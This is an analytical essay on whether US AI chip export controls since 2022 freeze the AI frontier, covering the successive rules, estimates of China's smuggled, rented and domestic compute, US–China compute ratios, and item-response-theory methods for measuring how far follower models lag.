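# Have compute controls frozen the AI frontier? The evidence since 2022

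## The chip controls since 2022 and the claim that they freeze the frontier

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy, make and, most recently, rent the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). China is the main target, though several of the rules have applied well beyond it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has revised the rules every year since. Such limits are called compute controls because people in the field use "compute" to mean the processing power that trains and runs AI models.

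A common complaint is that these controls freeze the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models publicly available at a given date. Critics say the controls keep today's leaders in front and shut latecomers out, including poor countries that nobody regards as a military threat. The complaint seems plausible but is vague, and the rules have changed so often that people sometimes argue about ones that no longer exist or, in one case, never came into force.

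### What the chips do

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, a developer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This is repeated for trillions of words. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Most of these calculations are independent, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can do them at the same time. The graphics processors (GPUs) that the American firm Nvidia first sold for video games turned out to suit this work very well.

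A rough calculation shows why the number of chips matters. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion words takes roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, by the standard rule of thumb of about six operations per weight per word. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Ten thousand H100s would finish in about twelve days, while a hundred would take more than three years, by which time the model would be outdated. Chips that share a training run must also constantly exchange partial results, so training time depends on the speed of the links between them too.

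Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less arithmetic than training, but the chip has to read through the weights for every word it produces, so memory limits its speed. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the speed of ordinary memory as about 25 gigabytes a second. If the same model fills 70 gigabytes, each word would take nearly three seconds at that rate. High-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build in stacks right next to the processor, delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough for almost fifty words a second.

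Chips are also much easier to control than the other things a developer needs. Algorithms spread through papers and employees' knowledge, and anyone can copy a dataset cheaply. Chips have to be fabricated, shipped, housed and powered, and very few firms can fabricate them. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to figures in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Chipmaking machinery is similarly concentrated, with the United States, Europe and Japan accounting for 89 percent of the value added in that industry. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, which leaves compute as the only American advantage. That is an advocate's judgment, and the part about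 algorithms is debatable, but it explains why Washington chose to control chips.

### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first rule on October 7, 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) described the aim as restricting China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors, because China's military and surveillance apparatus use all of these. Exporting chips to China at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product, now required a license that BIS would normally refuse. Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers and below (a smaller number means a more advanced process) could no longer get American equipment or help from Americans without a license.

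The limit applied only to chips that scored high enough on total processing performance (TPP), an index of raw processing power, and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the processing power but slowed the links on its two chips for China, the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists both at 400 gigabytes a second, though CSIS gives 300 for the H800. Chinese firms could legally buy these chips for about a year, and the laboratory DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

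In October 2023 BIS closed that gap. It dropped the link-speed test, cut the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, and added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area to catch small chips that buyers could combine. The new rules restricted the A800 and H800. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it tried another redesign, she would control the new chip "the very next day."

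The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the license requirement to buyers in 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, including Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS presumed that it would approve licenses for most of these countries, but buyers still had to wait for a decision that was at the US government's discretion. Companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent faced presumed refusal wherever in the world they operated. Some companies evidently missed this, because BIS had to repeat it in guidance from May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's client alert *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* covers.

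BIS turned to memory in December 2024, banning sales to China of high-bandwidth memory of grade HBM2E and above. According to CSIS, it chose that threshold because Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and the best AI processors from Huawei, China's leading designer of such chips, still depended on Samsung for it. The ban therefore also limited the chips China could make for itself. In the same package, BIS added 140 companies to its blacklist, the Entity List, and extended its controls to chipmaking tools made abroad with American technology.

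On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy freely. China, Russia and North Korea were among the countries facing presumed refusal. All other countries, including India, Israel and Singapore, were in the middle tier. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank critical of the rule, puts their number at about 120. The White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set the basic allowance for a middle-tier country at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington.

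The cap had exceptions. TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* lists an exemption for orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs, enough for most universities, and an allowance of up to 320,000 for buyers who met certain security requirements. Even so, a middle-tier country's basic allowance of 50,000 would have been less than a fifth the size of the largest data center operating in late 2025, Elon Musk's xAI Colossus site, which McGuire puts at the equivalent of about 275,000 Nvidia H200s.

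No country ever reached the cap. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. Most of the text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

Policy toward China meanwhile went back and forth. Nvidia had answered the 2023 rule with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which was weak at arithmetic but had fast memory, so it suited running models better than training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. By August the administration had reversed itself and approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, objected in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that such controls "should not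 be up for negotiation."

On December 8, 2025, the administration went further and approved sales to China of the H200, which by McGuire's figures has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The implementing rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the rule, a seller may ship at most half as many units of a chip to China as to American customers, an independent US laboratory must test the shipments, and Chinese orders may not delay American ones.

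All this time, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not legally import. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop companies from getting around the export rules through what *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls "remote computing arrangements". According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, since November 19 anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world has needed a license if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. An H200 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the threshold is around 760 H200s. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. In the same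 rule, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and, citing the risk of diversion to China, added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company.

### The freezing claim and how to test it

*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), written for CSIS while the tiers were still due to take effect, comes closest to a classic statement of the freezing claim. Harithas wrote that top-tier countries travel first class, while the middle tier is "stuck in coach", on the train but "kept at a distance from the front cabin". In an earlier CSIS guide, he and Andreas Schumacher described the controls on China as an attempt to trap the country in "a technological cul-de-sac". Among officials, Sullivan expressed a similar aim in September 2022, when he said that the United States should seek "as large a lead as possible"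 in technologies like AI.

ITIF also attacked the caps and agreed with the other critics about whom the rule would have capped, but it expected a different result. It warned that the caps "risk isolating U.S. firms from the global market" and leave an opening for Chinese suppliers, which is close to the opposite of a freeze. The stronger claim, that latecomers can never catch up, is not explicit in any of these passages. It comes from taking the train metaphor literally.

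Countries that industrialized late mostly did so by buying machines that others had invented. If a foreign government rations advanced chips, today's late-developing countries will find it harder to do the same with AI, and will have to rent access from those who own the chips, on terms the owners set and can change. The American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of the American firm Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their cyber capabilities. Although the tiers are gone, four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 are middle-income economies with no arms embargo against them.

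"Freezing" can mean at least four things, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on the others.

Taken literally, the claim that chip controls freeze the frontier is about the level of latecomers' models, and means that those models stop improving. Flat test scores over several years for the best models from China, India or the Gulf would support it, and a steady rise would refute it. Hardly anyone defends this version when it is stated so plainly. It matters because a popular rebuttal, which points to how good the latest Chinese model is, applies only to this version.

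The claim about distance is harder to dismiss. It holds that a follower's lag, the number of months since the frontier first reached the follower's current capability, does not shrink. Suppose a leader scores 120 on a test in January 2024 and gains a point every month, and a follower reaches each score eight months later. The follower scores 112 in January 2024 and 136 two years later, when the leader scores 144. The follower has gained 24 points and is well above the leader's starting score, but it is still eight months behind. A lag that holds steady or grows over several generations of models would support the claim, and a sustained fall would count against it. One impressive release proves little either way, because a follower's lag grows between its releases and drops suddenly with each new one.

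A third version of the claim is that no newcomer joins the leading group, whatever happens to the average follower. It would be consistent with the firms at the frontier in 2026 all being in the same few countries as in 2022. A model from a developer in a country under the controls would disprove it if the model matched the frontier on the day of its release. A new American laboratory at the frontier would not, because it can buy as many chips as it can pay for.

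The causal version of the claim, that latecomers trail because of the controls, matters most for policy and is the hardest to establish. Latecomers might instead trail because they have less money, fewer experienced researchers and a later start. A lag that widened after the rules began to have an effect would support the claim, as would laboratories that had the money and people for a larger model and lacked only the chips. The best evidence against it would come from countries the rules did not restrict. France and Japan could buy any chip on the market throughout these years. If their developers trail the frontier as far as China's do, or further, then free access to chips is not enough to catch up, and the controls cannot fully explain anyone's lag.

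### The opposite worry

Many people in Washington make the opposite complaint, that the controls leak too much to matter. The American Action Forum notes that chips still reach banned countries because enforcers cannot track them at scale, and points to the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, which delayed its targets without stopping them. CSIS cites investigative reports of smuggled orders worth more than $100 million each, some of them for entire servers. Renting computing power was an even larger gap, and it was legal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, calls smuggling and unregulated rental the two "back doors" and argues that no policy on chips makes sense until Washington shuts both. In late November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers,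 along with six other Southeast Asian companies.

Rhodium also estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 licenses, would double the American advantage in computing power over China in 2027, from six times to twelve. This is a scenario rather than a measurement, but even a much smaller effect would complicate the argument over freezing. If China's lag turns out to be short, that tells us about the controls as Washington enforced them, with leaks for most of four years, but it is weak evidence about what tight controls would do.

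Other skeptics think the controls are counterproductive. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that they gave Chinese firms a reason to buy Chinese, which decades of official pressure had failed to do. Chinese toolmakers held 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls and 35 percent in 2025. Beijing has since told companies to avoid American chips, including the newly approved H200, "unless absolutely necessary". McGuire reads the earlier Chinese refusal of the H20 as a bargaining ploy to win access to better chips, and he may be right. Whatever the motive, part of China's chip shortage since mid-2025 has resulted from Beijing's own choice rather than American rules.

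## How much computing power China has and what the shortage does

No public count of China's AI chips exists, so outsiders have estimated the total from company statements, trade records, court cases and satellite photographs. To add up chips of very different strength, they convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a method from the research group Epoch AI, which divides a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as about one, since Nvidia mainly improved the memory, and an H20 counts as less than a sixth. Because the measure ignores memory, it understates how useful the H20 is for running models. It also ignores software, which makes Huawei's chips look better than they are.

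The broadest recent total comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls. Its October 2026 figures, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put the computing power available to Chinese companies at about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. These totals include smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of the 2027 total, so China's computing power still comes mostly from products that the controls are supposed to keep from it.

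### Bought, smuggled and rented

Chinese companies legally bought the A800 and H800 until October 2023 and then the H20, with an interruption in 2025. Epoch AI's April 2026 report on smuggling, *Diversion and resale*, found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It put this at roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. A million H20s count as only about 150,000 H100s in such totals.

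The 300,000 figure is close to a minimum, because it covers only chips that turned up in indictments and investigative reporting. Epoch AI's median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a third of all computing power in China.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, suspect a higher figure. *No Red Flags* puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at over 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run more than a million H100s. Newer chips would do more work for the same electricity. Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. Some mismatch is normal, because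 China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues are persuaded by the prices, because some of the 2026 shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for an ordinary server. They count at least $11 billion worth of these shipments this year.

Individual cases are small next to these totals. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted chips to China. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that it would be the largest export-control case in American history. But $2.5 billion buys at most about 60,000 of Nvidia's best chips at around $40,000 each, so it would take several such cases to reach Epoch's median. Enforcement has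 been slow. Rhodium Group cites press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm it blacklisted in November, and delayed the listing for months.

Rented chips are the hardest to count because cloud companies do not publish how much they sell to Chinese customers. A May 2026 analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, probably near the low end. IFP's estimate of 1 million for 2026 is consistent with that, and IFP expected the number to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

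Renting was legal, and for a long time nobody in government knew how much of it there was. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency had begun to map it after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. IFP made its forecast before the November rule that requires licenses for such rentals. If the rule ended all renting, the 2027 total would fall by about a third, from 8.8 million to 6 million. Nobody knows yet how strictly the Bureau of Industry and Security will apply the rule.

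Chinese companies may also own chips abroad. Feith told the senators that a gap in the rules had apparently let their subsidiaries in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for months before the May 2026 guidance, but he gave no number. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200.

### What Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output have risen. For 2025, McGuire collected a Commerce Department figure of 200,000 chips, a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000, and reports from people familiar with the company's plans of 300,000 to 400,000. As a precaution, he also considered a "very aggressive" case of 800,000. Epoch AI, in a 2026 report on Huawei's plans, estimates that the company did make 800,000 in 2025. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two scenarios for that year.

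Washington seems to have greatly underestimated the number of chips. The conclusion analysts drew from the low numbers still holds, because Nvidia makes more chips and far better ones. By Epoch's estimate, Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million amount to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. Feith, citing IFP, gave the Senate a lower figure of 1 to 2 percent, but he compared Huawei with all American production.

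Much of what Huawei has sold was also partly made abroad. McGuire says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 ban. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

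### The H200s that Beijing turned down

Washington approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, but according to Feith, China had received none as of April 2026. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the rule would allow at most about 890,000 chips. They would provide as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026, with faster memory and better software.

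IAPS calculated that the full quota would raise China's processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That figure is probably too high, since it implies a baseline below 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Epoch expects from Huawei alone. Even so, analysts at IFP estimated that with chips of the H200's generation, Chinese laboratories could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money.

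Feith offered several explanations for the refusal. Some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips. Others may be waiting for Blackwells, or may know that Chinese firms already get better chips through smuggling and rental. In that last case, the refusal would deprive Chinese firms of much less than it appears to. The American conditions were also restrictive, and Washington might never have let sales reach the ceiling of 890,000.

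Still, Beijing may have passed up a chance to double the year's domestic supply, so its own choice could explain a good part of the 2026 shortage. The two governments' policies also reinforce each other, since Washington's reversals over the H20 give Beijing a reason to want its own chips.

### Why Huawei's chips fall short

A chip's speed depends first on how many transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, fit on a piece of silicon. Factories print transistors with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Netherlands has blocked their export to China since 2019. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, therefore has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times to get finer lines. Each extra pass adds cost, time, and another chance for error. SMIC's best mass-production process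 fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, fits about 224 million.

The obvious remedy is to make the chip bigger, but that lowers the yield. Defects fall roughly at random across a silicon wafer, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die, so the share of good dies drops exponentially as their area grows. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 fatal defects per square centimeter, about 45 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies would work, but only 26 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies. Those are the approximate die sizes of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, and its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, respectively. Epoch's researchers think Huawei shrank its dies for this reason as it moved from TSMC's factories to SMIC's. That would explain why the new chip has less processing power than the old one, which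 struck McGuire when he looked at Huawei's published plans.

Memory is the tightest limit at the moment. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Epoch's researchers estimate that Chinese suppliers will provide enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Another 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The remaining 750,000 will use a slower kind that provides 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300.

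Huawei uses the slow-memory version of its Ascend 950 chip for the first stage of answering a user. When a user sends a long document, the model first processes all of it at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but not much memory traffic. It then writes its answer a word at a time, which depends most on memory speed, so Huawei saves its scarce fast memory for a version of the chip that handles this second stage.

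The result is a large gap in performance per chip. The B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 2 quadrillion for the Ascend 950. At a somewhat higher precision, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100 from 2022. Based on the two companies' plans, Epoch and McGuire both project a gap of about seventeen times in 2027. The gap is much smaller per dollar. If the fast-memory Ascend costs $20,000, as Epoch guesses, it offers less than a third of the B300's arithmetic per dollar but about the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often matters more for answering users' questions.

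Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips, which can all exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384, and its new SuperPoD connects up to 8,192, though at that size the chips can no longer all communicate at full speed at once. Messages between distant chips pass through shared links and may be delayed, leaving chips idle while they wait for data. The size of the slowdown depends on the software and the model. It is smaller for a "mixture of experts", a model made of many sub-networks of which only a few process each word, because most of the messages between chips are tiny. Huawei does not publish the measurements needed to determine how well its largest systems perform. These systems also need more power and have more parts that can fail. In July, Cao (2026) reported in *Supernodes hold promise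 to break China's AI bottlenecks* that cost, power and scale were still obstacles for the Chinese companies building such clusters.

Software makes this worse. Nearly every AI developer has learned to work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

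That failure is no longer a good guide to what Chinese chips can do. DeepSeek says the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's December 2026 article *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines in detail. Huawei has also brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. McGuire had not expected Huawei to offer anything better than an H200 until the end of 2027.

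Even so, Epoch's researchers expect Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. They also expect the main constraint to shift from memory supply to chip manufacturing. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should shrink from 73 times to 11 times as Chinese memory factories expand, while its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory grows from about three times to nine.

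### How far ahead the United States is

Published ratios between American and Chinese computing power run from about two to twenty-five, mostly because they measure different things.

The smallest estimate of the American lead is for data centers of all kinds. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 56 gigawatts of capacity in the United States and over 24 in China in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a ratio of a little over two. China does not lack buildings or electricity. Rhodium estimates that the United States has about six times as much computing power as China, and IFP estimates that it has 16 times as much for training. Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's, but that figure compares one year's production by two companies. People who quote it as the gap between the two countries leave out the Nvidia chips that China has bought, smuggled or rented.

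The largest single sites also differ greatly in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the size of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centers in China. Epoch checks the images to see which buildings are finished and whether the fans on their cooling towers are turning. It estimates how much electrical power the computers use from the amount of cooling equipment, then combines that with company statements and the efficiency of the chips to estimate computing power.

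The Horinger site had one working building in mid-2025, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 it had about 81,000, according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centers. Epoch projects 141,000 for early 2028. The August figure is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest, and less than a third of what the first Colossus had in late 2025. Horinger also uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, well above what a real H100 needs. A Chinese laboratory that needs a very large cluster may therefore do better to rent one abroad, so the November rule could matter more for the biggest training runs than for China's total computing power.

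Rhodium Group's December 2026 study is the most useful of these for looking ahead, because it projects the ratio under two different American policies. It compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal with Beijing, and Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at seven in 2027 and then falls. In the second scenario, enforcement is strict, with no smuggling, unlicensed rental or H200 sales, and the ratio reaches twelve in 2027. After that, it depends heavily on how fast China can expand its own chipmaking.

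| Rhodium Group's scenario | US-China ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands quickly | 2030, if it expands slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with Beijing | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

By 2030, the ratio is the same whether Washington enforces the controls strictly and China succeeds at making chips, or Washington makes a deal and China fails. The choice of policy matters most if Chinese factories do badly, when it makes the difference between a ratio of five and one of seventeen. Rhodium's analysts think the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between strict enforcement and a deal, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and its own officials disagree. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) treats the belief that the United States could "lock in" its advantage as hubris.

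The fast expansion may be hard to achieve. Epoch AI worked through an optimistic case in which China increases the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and Nvidia would make about seven times as much even if its output stopped growing in 2028. Other Chinese designers such as Cambricon would add to Huawei's total, and not all of Nvidia's chips go to the United States, so a ratio of five is possible, but nearly everything would have to go right for China. China does not draw level in any of Rhodium's four outcomes.

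### Where the shortage shows

An AI company uses its chips to train the model it will release, to run experiments on how to train it, and to serve users. A shortage affects these uses unequally. If a leader with 600,000 chips and a follower with 100,000 each use 50,000 to train their next model, their training runs are the same size. The leader then has 550,000 chips left for experiments and users, eleven times the follower's 50,000, although it started with only six times as many. A company short of chips can therefore match a rival's training run, up to some size, by leaving a smaller share of its chips for experiments and users.

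The shortage does put pressure on training runs. By McGuire's figures, the compute for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, so a company whose supply only doubles each year falls behind. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Executives at Alibaba and Tencent have made similar complaints, according to Feith. Chinese companies have little reason to exaggerate the shortage, since that would advertise that American policy is hurting them. Inferior chips also slow training. Analysts at SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei's hardware delayed the training of a new DeepSeek model.

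The evidence on experiments is thinner, because laboratories rarely reveal how many they run. Before a developer uses tens of thousands of chips for months to train a model, it trains many small ones to compare recipes, and most of the ideas fail. A laboratory with a tenth of the spare chips has to test fewer ideas or test them at a smaller scale, where the results are less reliable. Good judgment about what to try can partly make up for this. IFP's sixteenfold gap in training compute is much wider than Rhodium's sixfold gap overall. That would be consistent with China using much of its scarce supply to serve users, but the two groups count differently, so the comparison may be weak evidence.

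Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. A company with few chips can serve more people by having each chip answer many of them at once. Once a chip has read a model's weights from memory, it can use them for a hundred conversations almost as easily as for one. Answering in large batches therefore produces far more words in total, but each user waits longer. SemiAnalysis lists large batches among the ways Chinese companies have adapted. It also found that Western hardware was still producing most of the text from DeepSeek's models at the time of its analysis.

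The shortage matters less for serving models outside China, because anyone with chips can run a Chinese model whose weights are public. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American infrastructure helps these models spread. A company in Brazil or Kenya can use such a model in an American data center without using any of its developer's chips.

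A benchmark score shows almost none of this. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for a finished model, so the score doesn't depend on how many chips the developer owns, how many customers can use the model at once, or how long they wait. When a laboratory lacks the computing power to run experiments, only its later models are affected, so the effect can take a year or more to show up in any score. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued early on that Chinese models might match American ones on benchmarks while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power, and with it the ability to put AI to work across an economy.

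That advantage matters more as AI does more of the work of building AI. A laboratory that uses its own models as researchers can run as many copies as its chips allow. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls believe this gives the United States a limited window to use its lead in compute, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees it as another step in the normal course of development. If Anthropic is right, two laboratories with equally good models could soon be in very different positions because one can run six times as many copies.

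## How a lag behind the frontier is measured

To measure how many months one AI model trails another, researchers need to score both on the same scale. No single benchmark can provide that scale for long. An early model and a far better one may both score zero on a hard mathematics test, and two strong models may both score close to 100 percent on an easy one. Often, the two models haven't taken the same tests. Researchers have borrowed a solution from education, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams.

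### One scale from many tests

Item response theory gives every test-taker a capability, θ, and every question a difficulty, δ. The chance that model i solves task j is

σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts the gap between a model's capability, θ, and a test's difficulty, δ, into the model's chance of success. That chance is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty, 73 percent when capability is one unit higher, and 88 percent when it is two units higher. A computer adjusts θ and δ until the formula matches the actual successes and failures as closely as possible. Two models that were never run on the same test can still get comparable scores if enough other models were run on both tests to establish which was harder.

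The arithmetic is simplest with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a model of capability θ has odds of e^(θ − δ) on a task of difficulty δ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their capability. A given difference in capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task.

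The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and Chinese models, uses this simple version. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated each benchmark task as one exam question and set the scale so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of success. It used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

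The other widely used scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It uses a model's total score on each benchmark instead of its results on individual tasks, and it adds a slope α for each benchmark, so that the expected score is σ(α × (capability − difficulty)). Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent. On WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, it needs about 35. The change in odds that one ECI point represents therefore varies by benchmark. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

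CAISI's results are easier to compare with each other because it gives every model the same tools and limits. Epoch AI covers many more models, but it combines its own test runs with scores from other testers, whose set-ups vary. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used 18,000 simulated situations to show that some common estimation methods rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread. This is more of a concern for CAISI's 35 models than for Epoch AI's much larger collection, although CAISI also uses a simpler formula, with less to estimate.

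Both scales use one number for a model's capability, though Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot fully describe it. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* rebuilds the ECI with four abilities, partly because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for AI. A single number is still a reasonable summary, since models good at one thing are usually good at others, but a developer can be three months behind in mathematics and a year behind in hacking.

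### Months and points

The simplest measure of distance is the capability gap, the difference in score between leader and follower on one date. The lag defined earlier is backward-looking, because it counts the months since the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how many months the follower will need to reach the frontier's current score. When people say that China is some number of months behind, they usually mean the backward-looking lag, which requires only scores and release dates.

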